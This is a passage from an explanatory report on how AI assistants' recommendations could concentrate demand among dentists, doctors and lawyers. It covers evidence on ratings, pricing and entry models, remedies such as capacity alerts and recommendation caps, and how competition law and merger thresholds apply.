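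Higher-rated doctors may also attract healthier or more careful patients, which would make the doctors look better than they are. Chen adjusted for patients' age and earlier health, among other things, and many of the ratings appeared only after the visits in the data, so they could not have influenced those patients' choice of doctor. The doctors had an average of just 5.3 reviews each, and a rating based on so few scores depends heavily on chance. This makes any real link between ratings and quality look weaker, so a rating based on 100 reviews is probably a better guide than these figures suggest.

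In *How Online Reviews Influence Doctor Selection*, Chen and Lee summarize the version of the study published in the *Journal of Marketing* and call online reviews "highly correlated with important measures of clinical quality". The 2018 draft called the correlations small but positive, which fits the draft's numbers better.

Chen also checked whether being rated leads doctors to please patients at the expense of their health. After their first rating, doctors ordered slightly more lab tests and scans, some of them possibly wasteful, but opioid prescriptions and patients' health did not clearly change.

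Smaller studies of specialists have mostly found no link between ratings and performance. Daskivich and co-authors at the Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles compared the ratings of 78 specialists on five websites with measures of their clinical performance and assessments by colleagues. Becker's Hospital Review's *Online physician ratings inaccurately indicate care quality study shows* reports that only 5% to 32% of the doctors in the lowest quarter for performance were also in the lowest quarter for ratings, depending on the website. If ratings had nothing to do with performance, the figure would be about 25%. The lowest quarter contains only about 19 doctors, so these percentages represent one to six people, too few to rule out a modest link.

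The five websites did agree with one another. According to Healthcare Dive, the researchers concluded that the sites measure the same thing and that it is "unrelated to performance". So an assistant that finds the same doctor rated highest on several review sites has little more evidence of that doctor's skill than one site would provide.

*Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care* (Okike, Peter-Bibb and colleagues, 2016) found no correlation between heart surgeons' online ratings and their patients' death rates within 30 days of bypass surgery. The study used the rates that five US states publish for every heart surgeon, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Few patients die so soon after a bypass, so one surgeon's rate also depends on chance, and a weak link would be hard to detect.

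Studies comparing patients' ratings of doctors with other doctors' opinions have had mixed results. *The Validity of Online Patient Ratings of Physicians* (McGrath, Priestley and colleagues, 2018) compared 1,142 doctors on a peer-selected list of "top doctors" with about 40,000 others in ten large cities. Overall, patients rated the two groups the same, though ratings differed in four specialties. *Coverage, Traits, and Geographic Distribution of Online Surgeon Reviews* (2026), a study of 201,154 American surgeons, found higher patient ratings among those whom peers had recognised. Some of that difference may come from the recognition itself, since patients who see a surgeon's award are likely to leave better reviews.

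The link between ratings and clinical quality is probably real but weak, and it is clearest in large samples and routine care. Moving patients to higher-rated doctors should therefore improve their treatment a little and their experience rather more, because most reviews describe manners and service. When two people independently classified a sample of Yelp reviews for Chen, 81% of the reviews on which they agreed covered service and 44% covered clinical matters. Patients do value a doctor who listens, but the gain is small for a wait that Chartock found to be about 30% longer for each extra tenth of a star.

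Concentrated demand would be less likely to harm clients if assistants had better measures of quality. Nursing homes are the clearest example, because an assistant with web search could find official ratings based on inspections. No comparable body of research exists on whether client reviews of lawyers and financial advisers reflect the quality of their work.

### Better matches at higher prices

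Even when an assistant finds each client a better provider, the provider may keep most of the benefit by charging more. The standard model of this is the simulation by Calvano and colleagues, which an earlier section described briefly for its findings on concentration.

1. The researchers create buyers and products. Each product has a list of characteristics and each buyer a list of tastes. Multiplying the two gives what the product is worth to that buyer, apart from a random error. If a patient gives gentleness a weight of 2 and speed a weight of 1, and a dentist scores 1.5 and 1, a visit is worth 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1, or 4.
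2. Buyers rate a few products each, so that only about 1.2% of all possible ratings exist, as in real datasets.
3. An algorithm uses those ratings to estimate everyone's tastes and every product's characteristics, and from these it predicts the missing ratings.
4. Buyers then shop in two ways. Without help, they inspect products in random order, at a small cost each time, and stop when they find one that is good enough. With help, they see the product with the highest predicted rating first, and either buy it or search on.
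5. Sellers set their prices in each case, knowing how buyers will shop and what rivals charge.

The results depend on whether products differ mainly by taste, like novels, or mainly by a quality that everyone wants, like batteries. *Artificial Intelligence Algorithmic Recommendation and Competition* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2025) reports these changes from unaided search.

| Products differ by | HHI | Buyers' gain if prices stayed the same | Prices |
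|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | +100% | +1.2% | +15% |
| Both | +215% | +2.7% | +9% |
| Quality | +153% | +5.8% | +7% |

Buyers get products that suit them better and spend less effort searching, but higher prices take away most of that gain. They are still better off in most versions of the model, though they can be worse off where products differ mainly by taste. Calvano (2026), presenting *AI, Algorithmic Recommendations and Competition* in June, concluded that recommendations probably benefit buyers overall.

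Prices rise largely because good matching sends each seller the people who like it most. Suppose a session with a therapist is worth $150 to clients who suit that therapist and $100 to everyone else. If clients arrive at random and half are good matches, a $100 fee brings in $100 per enquiry and a $150 fee brings in $75, because half the clients leave, so the therapist charges $100. If an assistant raises the share of good matches to 80%, a $150 fee brings in $120 per enquiry, so the therapist charges $150. The well-matched clients then pay what the session is worth to them, so the therapist gets the whole benefit of the match.

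As the recommendation algorithm gets more data, buyers at first gain from better matches, then lose as prices rise. When Calvano and colleagues required the algorithm to recommend the same products to everyone, prices fell, but matches became so much worse that buyers lost overall. Clients who ask an assistant only for a good dentist nearby, and all get the same three names, are in roughly the same position.

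The model assumes that sellers can serve any number of buyers and change their prices freely. Most dentists and doctors can do neither, so concentrated demand would mean longer waits for insured patients. The price results fit lawyers, financial advisers and cosmetic dentists better. The model also keeps the number of sellers fixed, so it can't show how new firms would affect the results.

Buyers in the model also know how much they liked what they bought, and they report it with only small errors. Clients of a surgeon or a tax lawyer often don't know how good the service was, so they would gain less from better matching than the model's buyers do. The algorithm also ignores prices. The models in the physician experiment took prices into account, and a seller who loses recommendations by charging more has a reason to keep prices down.

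*Recommender Systems and Competitive Harm* (Garcia Pires, Mardan and Tremblay, 2025), a report for the Norwegian competition authority, presents another model, in which recommendations lower prices in mature mass markets and raise them in young niche ones. The report also cites evidence from online travel agencies, where personalised recommendations helped travellers discover obscure hotels and let the hotels charge more. Routine cleanings are closer to a mass market, and specialist work on international custody disputes is closer to a niche.

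### How a correct ranking can leave a client worse off

An assistant that takes prices into account and ranks every option correctly can still harm some buyers, according to a model that Guo, Xu and Zhang published in November 2026. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* describes a market with three products of high, middle and low quality. A shopping site sells two of them, and the third is hard to find without AI. Buyers who compare two products give too much weight to whichever feature stands out, price or quality, and in the model's outcomes this is always price. The assistant knows each buyer's tastes, ranks all three products by their true value for money, and shows the best two.

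This example applies their reasoning to three law firms, using invented numbers. The client counts only 60% of the work's value because the fees stand out more.

| Firm | True worth to the client | Fee before the assistant | Fee with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $400 | $380 |
| B | $800 | (client doesn't know of it) | $250 |
| C | $400 | $100 | $90 |

Before the assistant, the client compares A and C. A seems to offer $200 after its fee (60% of $1,000, minus $400) and C seems to offer $140, so the client picks A and actually gains $600. The assistant then correctly ranks A first and B second and shows both. A has cut its fee and now seems to offer $220, but B seems to offer $230, so the client picks B and gains $550, which is $50 less than before.

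Guo and colleagues call this an alignment paradox. It affects only some buyers. In the example, where the site sells the best and the cheapest product, buyers as a group gain from the assistant. The harm comes from the second name on the list, so an audit that checked only whether the best provider came first would miss it.

They also find that if the site sells the high- and middle-quality products and the assistant adds the cheap one, both of the site's prices sometimes rise, because the middle seller gives up on thrifty buyers. Suppose 60 clients would pay a middling law firm $1,000, and 30 more would come if it charged $600. The lower fee brings in $54,000 and the higher one $60,000, so the firm charges $1,000 and leaves the thrifty clients to the cheapest firm. Because the middling firm isn't lowering its fee to attract those clients, the top firm can charge more too. Buyers as a group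 may gain or lose, depending on how close the three firms are in quality.

If the AI picks the product for them, buyers avoid the mistake in the example, but they can still lose. Buyers who fixate on price push sellers to keep prices low. An AI that gives quality its full weight removes that pressure, and when both of the site's prices rise as a result, buyers as a group are worse off.

This is a theoretical result that nobody has tested on real clients. In the model, the assistant has perfect information about quality, which no assistant has for surgeons or solicitors. Each seller also charges everyone the same price, whereas many lawyers quote each client separately and can offer thrifty clients a discount without earning less from the rest. The model applies best to services with advertised flat fees, such as wills, house purchases and simple divorces.

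### Four biases against a new practice

These pricing models include only sellers already in the market, but concentration may do more damage by discouraging new ones. *Recommender Systems and Supplier Competition on Platforms* (Fletcher, Ormosi and Savani, 2023) describes four biases that arise even when a recommendation system is designed only to please its users.

| Bias | What the system does | Effect on a new dental practice |
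|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Recommends popular options more often than people's preferences justify | Its 12 excellent reviews lose to a rival's 900 mixed ones |
| Incumbency | Recommends established options because it has more data about them | Few websites mention it yet, so it stays off the shortlist even if its patients are delighted |
| Homogeneity | Keeps offering each person more of what they chose before | Patients who have always used large clinics hear only about large clinics |
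| Conformity | Offers the same things to people with similar profiles | If its first patients are students, it rarely comes up when families ask |

Popularity and incumbency usually go together, but not always. A practice that opened last year and filled its appointments through a local employer is popular, but an assistant may find almost nothing written about it.

Fletcher and colleagues mostly describe systems that learn from clicks, purchases and ratings. An assistant that reads web pages is more like a system that matches descriptions, which works better for newcomers because it doesn't need their sales history. A new dentist can therefore reduce incumbency bias by publishing a detailed website. The audits of restaurants suggest that popularity bias is harder to overcome. Homogeneity and conformity bias arise only when an assistant knows something about the client, so they will probably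 matter more as assistants remember more about their users.

These biases can also affect fees. A provider that assistants favour for its popularity can charge more or take less care without losing its place. Rivals with a realistic chance of overtaking it may cut their fees, which is good for clients. If rivals have no such chance, Fletcher and colleagues expect prices to rise across the market.

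Clients are slow to notice when new providers stop entering the market. Suppose a town's ten dentists are each 90% busy, one retires every three years, and nobody opens a new practice because no assistant would mention it. After nine years, seven dentists are left. The town still has enough patients to fill nine dentists' schedules, so the remaining practices can treat only 78% of them unless they hire. Yet the HHI has risen only to about 1,430.

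Word of mouth put newcomers at a disadvantage too, because they had few past clients to recommend them. Fletcher and colleagues also point out that popularity bias can help the best products rise to the top. The biases harm clients only when they keep out a good practice, and an assistant with no data on new practices can't tell the good ones from the poor ones.

### The power of the favourite and the power of the assistant

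A favoured provider has power over its clients if they have no good alternative. It can raise its fees, keep clients waiting or spend less time on each case. An assistant has power over providers if they can't reach clients without it, even in a market where every provider is small.

Suppose a city has 200 dentists, each with 0.5% of the patients, so the HHI is 50. Each dentist gets 40 new patients a year, 32 of them through the same assistant, which recommends every dentist equally often. Judged by providers' market shares, this market is extremely competitive. The company behind the assistant then starts charging dentists $100 for each new patient and stops recommending those who refuse.

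If a new patient is worth $300 in profit, a dentist who refuses to pay the company loses $9,600 a year, while paying costs $3,200. Every dentist therefore pays, and the company collects $640,000 a year. Each dentist still gets the same number of patients, so the HHI is still 50. Where dentists set their own fees, patients will probably pay part of the charge. Where insurers fix the fees, dentists may recover it by shortening appointments.

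Fletcher and colleagues call this "bottleneck" power, and it is strongest when each client uses only one platform. By contrast, if one dentist treats 40% of a town's patients, but they found that dentist through friends, insurers' directories and several assistants, the dentist has power over patients and no assistant has much power over the dentist. A powerful assistant could even protect clients from a powerful provider by no longer recommending it if it raises its fees.

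An assistant that sells its recommendations could harm clients more if they can't spot a bad one. In the model by Calzolari and colleagues, buyers inspect the recommended product and keep searching if it is poor. A platform that wants to push a favoured product therefore does best by showing it to at most 32% of the buyers whom another product would suit better. The favoured seller lowers its price to keep some buyers who don't much like its product, and rivals respond by lowering theirs. Buyers still lose a little overall, but the sellers that the platform pushes aside bear most of the harm.

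Without that check, the harm is much larger. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a market of six sellers in which an AI with known biases chooses among them. The platform learned by trial and error how to rank sellers, and sellers learned to write descriptions that appeal to the AI.

| Who learns to exploit the AI | Change in buyers' gain |
|---|---|
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
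| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Both | −37.1% |

Sellers' tactics helped buyers when the platform ranked by quality, because better sellers earned more and could spend more on their descriptions. The tactics did no harm even when payments counted for two thirds of the ranking, and they became very harmful only when the platform ranked purely by payment.

Affonso's AI is a formula whose biases are based on tests of older models, and most of the harm came from its bias toward options near the top of the list. List order barely affects several newer models, so the same tactics would probably do less damage today. But a company that runs its own assistant doesn't need to exploit a position effect, because it can leave a provider out. A patient may never find out that the assistant passed over a better surgeon, so the check that limits the harm in Calzolari and colleagues' model is weak in the professions.

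## What assistants, professions and clients can do

AI companies, professional bodies and clients can reduce some of these harms without an antitrust case. The best-tested response is to show clients which providers have room for new clients.

### Showing who has room

An assistant that knows a dentist is fully booked can suggest another, so its shortlist changes as appointments fill up, which weakens the premise that every client hears the same names. In the freight simulation, displaying remaining capacity reduced concentration more than any other change, and there is also evidence from real markets.

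*Buyer uncertainty about seller capacity* (Horton, 2019) studied an online marketplace where employers invite freelancers to apply for jobs. Employers often invited freelancers who had no time. Freelancers accepted fewer invitations the more hours they were already working and the more invitations they had.

Horton's study suggests that a freelancer's refusal makes the employer less likely to hire anyone at all, even though the employer can invite someone else, but the estimate was imprecise. The study used time zones, which affect a freelancer's chance of accepting but are unrelated to the job. An invitation sent from Miami at 10:38 in the morning arrives in Lahore in the early evening and in Manila late at night, so the freelancer in Lahore is more likely to be awake and accept.

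The marketplace then let freelancers state on their profiles how much time they had. Those who said they had plenty got more invitations, turned down a smaller share, quoted lower prices and were more likely to be hired. Horton roughly calculates that the feature could have raised the combined gains of employers and freelancers by as much as 6%.

The benefit of letting freelancers state their availability faded, because claiming to be available was free and an invitation is worth having even if you decline it. When the feature was new, 45% of freelancers said they had more than 30 hours a week available. By 2021, 89% did, according to *Costly Capacity Signaling Increases Matching Efficiency* (Filippas, Horton and colleagues, 2025). Freelancers who said this accepted 37.9% of invitations, almost the same as the 37.8% among those who said only that they were open to offers.

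The marketplace therefore tried charging freelancers to say they were available. From July to October 2021, freelancers in some technical fields could rent a badge reading "available now" for about 30 cents a week. A random half of 84,425 employers could see the badges, which did not affect the order of search results. Compared with the other half, these employers sent 9.7% more invitations to badge holders and no fewer to other freelancers, and they signed 2.6% more contracts overall. Two years later, freelancers were still getting about 50% more invitations on days when they rented the badge, though they chose the days themselves.

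Badge holders were busier than the others. In the three months before the experiment, they had received more invitations (4.5 on average, against 3.0) and accepted a larger share (53% against 44%). A rule that sent work to whoever looked idle would have sent it to people less likely to accept. An assistant that assumed a dentist with few reviews had spare capacity could make the same mistake.

A trial in the National Health Service tested something closer to an assistant's shortlist. The system English family doctors use to refer patients to specialists listed 99 options for each search, and some doctors picked the local hospital. BIT, a British behavioural research organisation, helped redesign the screen so that a red flag marked clinics with very long waits and a green box at the top named three nearby clinics with room. Doctors could still choose a flagged clinic, but a pop-up prompted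 them to discuss the wait with the patient.

In a randomized trial in East London in 2016, referrals to flagged clinics fell by 38%. In another part of London the next year, they fell by 20%, and referrals to clinics marked green rose by 14%, though that rise could be due to chance. BIT helped design the alerts it was testing, but no other response in this section has been tested in trials with real patients.

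NHS England's *Diversion of referrals* describes a national roll-out in which patients see the colours too. One known weakness, according to NHS England's *capacity alerts guidance*, is that the system shows waits for a whole specialty, so an orthopaedic clinic may look free even though its hand surgeon is booked for months.

### Who would supply the diary

Capacity data is useful only if it is accurate, and the data that American insurers publish often isn't. *Inaccuracies related to accepting new patient flags* (Haeder and Xu, 2025) describes a study in which callers posing as patients checked whether doctors and psychologists in insurers' directories were taking new patients. This information was wrong or missing in 26.8% of the 20,514 entries they could verify, and in 44.3% of those for psychologists.

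Of the providers the directories listed as accepting patients, 17% were not. An assistant that relied on these directories would send about one in six patients to a provider who was not accepting them. Error rates ranged from 13% to 69% across insurers, so better directories are possible.

Live appointment diaries avoid the problem, and some assistants now have them. Since August 2026, adults in the United States have been able to see and book open healthcare appointments in Google's Gemini app, which draws on the 200,000 or more providers on Zocdoc, according to HLTH's *Zocdoc and Google Bring Real-Time Healthcare Appointment Booking to Gemini* (2026). *Yelp Partners with Zocdoc to Launch Real-Time Healthcare Appointment Booking* (Pennic, 2026) reports that Zocdoc also runs the booking in Yelp's assistant. Zocdoc connects to more than 175 electronic record systems, according to its *Structured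 Information for AI Systems*.

Zocdoc charges providers its standard booking fee when a patient finds them through Gemini. A doctor who doesn't use Zocdoc can't appear through this link, however many free appointments the practice has. Clients therefore get accurate information about capacity only for providers who pay, and one company gains some of the bottleneck power described in the previous section.

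A public standard would weaken that power. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, has a voluntary pledge for health technology companies and medical practices. CMS's *Health Tech Ecosystem Categories* includes Modern Scheduling, whose members must publish current appointment slots through an open standard and let patients book, move and cancel appointments from any app. CMS added this category only in July 2026, and none of the programme is regulation, according to Physicians Practice's *7 ways to get your practice ready* (2026).

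Hospitals and large groups will probably join first, because they have technical staff. If assistants prefer providers they can book, early disclosure could move patients away from independent practices.

Lawyers would be harder to include. An open half-hour for a first consultation is weak evidence that a firm has time for a two-year custody dispute, and the firm has to check for conflicts of interest before it can accept anyone. Lawyers also have no equivalent of Medicare to set a common standard. A paid badge like the freelancers' might suit them better. A directory or bar association could charge firms a small weekly fee to advertise that they are taking new clients.

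### Capping the number of recommendations

Even if an assistant can see live appointment diaries, it can recommend the same dentist to 300 people within the same hour. Its developer could prevent this by limiting how often it recommends each provider, which again weakens the premise that everyone gets the same names.

*Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (Chiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested such caps in New York City, where pupils rank high school programmes and an algorithm assigns the places. The city already tells applicants how likely each of the more than 900 programmes is to admit them. In simulations, the researchers recommended good nearby programmes to every pupil who had at least a 99% chance of getting into them. As more pupils followed the advice, the programmes turned many of these applicants away. Pupils with the fewest good schools nearby suffered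 most.

The researchers then used past years' data to work out how many recommendations each programme could absorb while still admitting at least 80% of such pupils, and capped recommendations at that number. In a randomized trial in the 2025–26 admissions year, 16.4% of 444 pupils who received capped recommendations applied to a recommended programme. In the control group, 10.5% applied to one they would have been recommended. No programme rejected a pupil to whom the researchers had recommended it.

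The trial shows that people act on capped recommendations, but it hardly tests whether the caps work. Only about 73 pupils applied to a recommended programme, too few to crowd many schools. The evidence that caps prevent congestion comes from the simulations.

If one in five people who see a dentist's name books an appointment, a dentist with 12 openings a month can take 60 recommendations a month. If three assistants each recommend the dentist 60 times, they will send 36 patients for the 12 openings, so the companies that run them would have to share their counts or divide the limit of 60 among them.

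### Moving the list along

VolunteerMatch, an American website that connects volunteers with charities, has tried a simpler method that needs no data on capacity. The site used to show everyone in the same postal area the same listings in the same order, so some charities got far more volunteers than they needed and others got none. Stanford's *Researchers tap data science to aid volunteering nonprofits* (2026) describes how researchers wrote a new ranking, SmartSort, which moves a listing down once somebody responds to it.

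*Redesigning VolunteerMatch's Search Algorithm* found that with SmartSort, the redesigned algorithm, 8% more listings got at least one response each week in Dallas–Fort Worth and Southern California, without a significant fall in total responses. The site made SmartSort its default. Volunteers may be easier to redirect than patients, since many would be as happy sorting tins at one food bank as at another.

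Rotating an assistant's shortlist would work in the same way only if the rotation included providers beyond the usual candidates. An assistant that rotates eight favourites among 200 dentists, as in the earlier example, already varies its lists but never recommends the other 192.

Longer shortlists may not reduce concentration much. If everyone in the ten-dentist town gets the same five names instead of three, and people choose evenly among them, the HHI of new patients falls from 3,333 to 2,000. But if most people take the first name, adding two more makes little difference. In the freight simulation, longer lists sometimes raised concentration.

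### Giving newcomers a share

An assistant that always recommends the provider with the best record never learns about the others. It could instead explore, which means sometimes recommending a provider partly to find out how good they are. Some ratings would then go to providers who have few, which would weaken the cycle in which recommendations lead to ratings and ratings lead to more recommendations.

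Suppose a city has 200 dentists and 8,000 new patients a year. Twelve of the dentists are newcomers with fewer than 20 reviews, and the assistant never names them. Its developer then reserves one recommendation in ten for them. Patients who ask the assistant choose evenly among the names they get, the rest spread evenly across all 200 dentists, and one patient in ten leaves a review.

| Share of new patients who ask the assistant | New patients a year for each newcomer, without and with the reserve | Years to reach 20 reviews, without and with the reserve |
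|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28 and 48 | 7 and 4 |
| 90% | 4 and 64 | 50 and 3 |

While most people still choose a practice in other ways, the reserve brings each newcomer only 20 extra patients a year. Once nearly everyone asks the assistant, the reserve is almost the only way a newcomer can get started. The figures are optimistic, because patients who see a practice with three reviews listed beside two with 400 each may avoid the one with three. If they are half as likely to choose it, the reserve brings 12 extra patients a year instead of 20.

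The cutoff of 20 reviews is also too low. Only an outstanding newcomer overtakes an established rival on the adjusted rating with 20 reviews, and one that is slightly better than the rival needs about 50.

Pallais's experiment with randomly hired freelancers is good evidence that a first job and a public evaluation help beginners. The evidence on concentration is theoretical. *Supplier competition on subscription-based platforms in the presence of recommender systems* (Castellini, Fletcher and colleagues, 2023) models a fixed-price subscription service that recommends content. In the model, biases in the recommendations made the market more concentrated and raised barriers to entry, even when users were rational and the platform didn't favour its own products. More exploration reduced these effects but made recommendations less relevant in the short run.

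In a four-week trial with a similar trade-off, a job-matching site gave more exposure to users it thought likely to leave. Total matches rose, but some users with better match scores may have received less exposure as a result, according to *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026). The trial's design can't show whether the extra exposure caused the rise.

A less relevant recommendation wastes somebody's evening on a streaming service, but it could do more harm in medicine, where the patient who tries the newcomer bears the risk and later patients get the information. Suppose the newcomers' fillings fail 10% of the time and the favourites' 7.5%. If each of the 240 patients whom the reserve sends to newcomers in the 30% case has one filling, six more fillings fail in the city each year.

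The risk of suggesting a new practice is probably smaller than its short review record makes it look. Ratings track clinical quality only weakly, and a dentist with no reviews has a licence and may have practised elsewhere for twenty years. A new practice can also usually offer an earlier appointment. Suggesting one seems acceptable for check-ups, wills and tax returns, provided the assistant tells the client that the practice is new. It is much harder to defend for surgery or a criminal trial, where a poor result may be permanent.

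### Asking about the need

When a client asks only for a good dentist nearby, an assistant could first ask what they need. Suppose patients in the ten-dentist town have three equally common needs, such as implants, nervous children and evening appointments. For each need, the assistant names the same famous dentist and two others who suit that need. If patients choose evenly among the three names they get, the famous dentist gets 33% of them and six others get 11% each. The HHI of new patients is about 1,850, compared with 3,333 if everyone got the same three names.

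Providers also prefer some clients to others. A divorce firm may want only cases with large assets, and a family doctor may have stopped taking patients with complex conditions. A team that included Daniela Saban ranked the users of a matching service by both sides' preferences and by the users' history and activity. In field tests, matches rose by 27% in Houston and by over 37% in Austin, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2024). Neither test measured how widely the matches were spread.

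To match clients with providers who suit them, assistants need clients to disclose more about themselves and providers to publish whom they serve well. Firms could also use this matching to avoid expensive clients. For example, an assistant that learns that a clinic prefers simple cases might stop recommending it to the people who most need care.

### Reviews that move, and records assistants can read

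A dentist who leaves a large clinic to open a practice usually loses the reviews earned there. Portable reviews would follow the professional to a new practice or another directory. A dentist with 300 reviews averaging 4.6 would start the new practice with an adjusted rating of 4.58 instead of the 4.30 given to someone with no reviews.

Letting professionals keep their reviews when they change jobs would weaken the loop between recommendations and ratings for those who move, but it would not help new graduates. Some of the reviews would be about the old clinic's receptionist or parking, and any fake reviews would move too. No trial seems to have measured how portable reviews affect where clients go.

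Official quality records give assistants a better basis for ranking providers than ratings and visibility. In Ibrahim and Zaki's audit, such records led an assistant to better nursing homes, but it found almost none for doctors.

CMS now publishes a machine-readable *National Provider Directory* that anyone can download, and intends it to include licences and quality scores. AINPI's outside audit, *NPD Provenance & Variance Insights*, found that about 90% of the April 2026 version came from a register that providers fill in themselves. The directory marked 96.7% of practitioners as active, but the auditors estimated the true figure at 85% to 90%. Most licence entries had no dates, so an assistant could not tell whether those licences were current.

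Insurers' data is more regulated. According to CMS's *Provider Directory API*, private Medicare plans and Medicaid plans must publish their directories through a public interface. Published directories can still contain errors, though, as Haeder and Xu found with other insurers.

Better records could also mislead, because a surgeon who takes the sickest patients will have more deaths than one who refuses them. In *Medicare claims data release*, the American Medical Association warns that raw Medicare data without context leads to false conclusions. The association has an interest in limiting such comparisons because it represents doctors, but its criticism would be fair if an assistant reported death rates without adjusting for how sick the patients were.

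### Auditing again and again

An audit of an assistant goes out of date when the assistant is next updated. Repeated outside audits would show whether its shortlists are narrowing and whether the providers it names are good. These audits could be modeled on research into insurers' directories. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *provider directory inaccuracies report brief* describes repeated checks in which callers pose as patients to find out how long errors last.

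Auditors have to ask an assistant the same question many times because its answers vary. If a dentist has about a 10% chance of being named, an auditor needs about 380 answers to estimate that chance to within three percentage points. With five common questions in each of 100 towns, that is 190,000 answers for each assistant. Software can collect them, but the auditor also has to match the names to real providers and their owners, or three branches of one chain will be counted as three competitors.

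Audits would let professional bodies notice a problem before it shows up in patient records and check whether a remedy, such as a reserve for newcomers, has worked, though audits do not spread demand by themselves.

### What providers do for themselves

Popular providers often spread demand unintentionally, either by raising their fees, which sends price-conscious clients elsewhere, or by closing their lists to new clients. Closing a list spreads demand only if assistants have up-to-date information. The directories in Haeder and Xu's study still listed many practices as open when they were closed to new patients, so a doctor with no room may keep getting calls from people who could have booked elsewhere.

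Less visible providers are more likely to rewrite their web pages so that assistants name them, which marketers call generative engine optimization. The practice is based on the premise that assistants rank by visibility. The best test is a mock shop run by Allouah and colleagues, where rewriting a product's description raised its sales on average but usually made no clear difference. The assistant was shown every product, so the test did not measure whether rewriting helps a provider get onto the list that an assistant chooses from.

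That first step matters more to a new practice. Judging by the Bali restaurants, a newcomer with a bare web page can probably gain by publishing its prices, services and opening hours, though restaurants with good websites may also be better run in other ways. Established practices can also pay for more pages, articles and help.

Providers that improve their web pages to get more recommendations from AI assistants lose much of the gain once their competitors do the same. If one of eight equally popular dentists gains 5 percentage points, that dentist's share rises from 12.5% to 17.5%. If all eight improve their pages equally, each is back at 12.5% and has paid a marketing company. Clients benefit if the new pages contain useful facts, but phrases meant only to win recommendations give the assistant more text to read and no better basis for choosing.

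### What clients can do

Clients can choose not to rely on one assistant's recommendations. If they ask a second assistant, they will often get different names, at least for lawyers. They can also ask for practices that opened recently or have appointments this week, which makes the assistant look beyond the most prominent names.

Clients could also choose an assistant that works for them rather than for a platform. LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* describes two kinds of agent that MIT researchers distinguish. A "bowling-shoe" agent comes from the platform that hosts the transaction, like rented shoes at a bowling alley, and may never mention a competitor's better offer. A "bring-your-own" agent belongs to the user and works across sites. A patient's own assistant could compare Zocdoc's doctors with those in other directories, which Zocdoc has little reason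 to do.

This depends on whether clients' assistants can access directories. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the AI search company Perplexity from using its shopping agent on Amazon, which alleged that the agent had entered its site without permission. If directories can exclude clients' assistants in the same way, those assistants will be able to use only information on the open web.

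### Which responses have the best evidence

The table lists the responses by how directly the evidence shows that they would spread demand, with the strongest evidence first. Only the capacity alerts have gone through randomized trials with patients.

| Response | Best evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Showing who has room | Randomized trials in the NHS and in freelance hiring | Live data, possibly through a paid gatekeeper |
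| Moving listings down after a response | Field experiments with volunteers | Some clients see a less suitable name first |
| Asking about the need | Field tests that counted matches, not their spread | Clients disclose more, and firms can avoid difficult cases |
| Official quality records | Audits of assistants' answers | Misleading figures without adjustment |
| A share for newcomers | A randomized trial of the benefit to beginners; theory alone on concentration | Less relevant recommendations |
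| Rewriting web pages | A mock shop and a correlation among restaurants | Spending that largely cancels out |
| Capping recommendations | Simulation alone on congestion | Shared counts between rival companies |
| Longer shortlists | Simulation alone, with mixed results | More for the client to compare |
| Portable reviews | None | Old and fake reviews move too |

Repeated audits are not in the table because they measure concentration without changing it. Two of the better-supported responses, capacity alerts and moving listings down, also require little effort from the client, who still sees a short list and can insist on the favourite.

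## What competition law and professional rules can reach

If every patient in a town chooses the same dentist, nobody has broken competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids monopolizing a market, which requires both monopoly power and conduct that shuts out rivals by means other than serving customers better. A firm that becomes a monopoly through skill, superior service or luck commits no offence and may charge what it likes. European Union law also allows a company to hold a dominant position but forbids it to abuse that position. Unlike US law, it can treat a dominant firm's unfairly high prices as abuse, though authorities seldom bring such cases.

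Competition law covers abuse of dominance (monopolization in American law), agreements that restrict competition, and mergers that would reduce it. A professional will rarely have a large enough market share to be dominant. American courts seldom find monopoly power in a firm with less than half of its market, and the European Commission seldom finds dominance below 40%. In the ten-dentist town, even if all ten dentists start out half empty, the favourite can take only 20% of patients without expanding. A company that sells tax software or provides an assistant could reach a share of 40% or 50%.

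The American search case against Google shows the difference between being popular and breaking competition law. Google handled about 90% of US searches for years, according to the Department of Justice, but the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* describes the violation as maintaining monopolies through exclusive distribution agreements, which made Google the default on phones and browsers. Google is appealing on the ground that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The government accepts that principle but says the agreements were not competition on the merits.

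### Mergers in the ten-dentist town

Under merger law, by contrast, an authority can block a purchase without showing that anyone has behaved badly. The 2023 Merger Guidelines of the FTC and the Justice Department presume that a merger is harmful if it adds more than 100 points to the HHI and either raises the index above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. The FTC's chairman kept the guidelines in force in February 2025, after the change of administration. They don't bind the courts, and the agencies can rewrite them, as they did in 2023 when they lowered the HHI threshold from the 2,500 set in 2010.

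In the lopsided version of the ten-dentist town, where one dentist has 30% of patients, three have 15% each and six have about 4% each, the HHI is 1,679, which is below the guidelines' threshold. The guidelines apply only to mergers, so they wouldn't apply even if recommendations alone pushed the index to 3,000. If two of the practices wanted to merge, nearly every combination would cross the threshold.

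| Merger | Rise in HHI | HHI afterwards | Presumed harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The favourite and a 15% practice | 900 | 2,579 | Yes |
| Two 15% practices | 450 | 2,129 | Yes |
| The favourite and a 4% practice | 250 | 1,929 | Yes |
| A 15% practice and a 4% practice | 125 | 1,804 | Yes, barely |
| Two 4% practices | 35 | 1,714 | No |

Agencies usually count patients or revenue, which follow recommendations slowly. When the same lopsided figures were used as shares of recommendations, the favourite had only 13.9% of patients after ten years and the HHI was 1,026. If the favourite then bought one of the next three practices, the HHI would rise by about 306 to 1,332. The merger would raise no presumption under the guidelines, even though the merged firm would have 45% of the assistant's recommendations. An agency can consider such evidence, but it would have to know to look for it.

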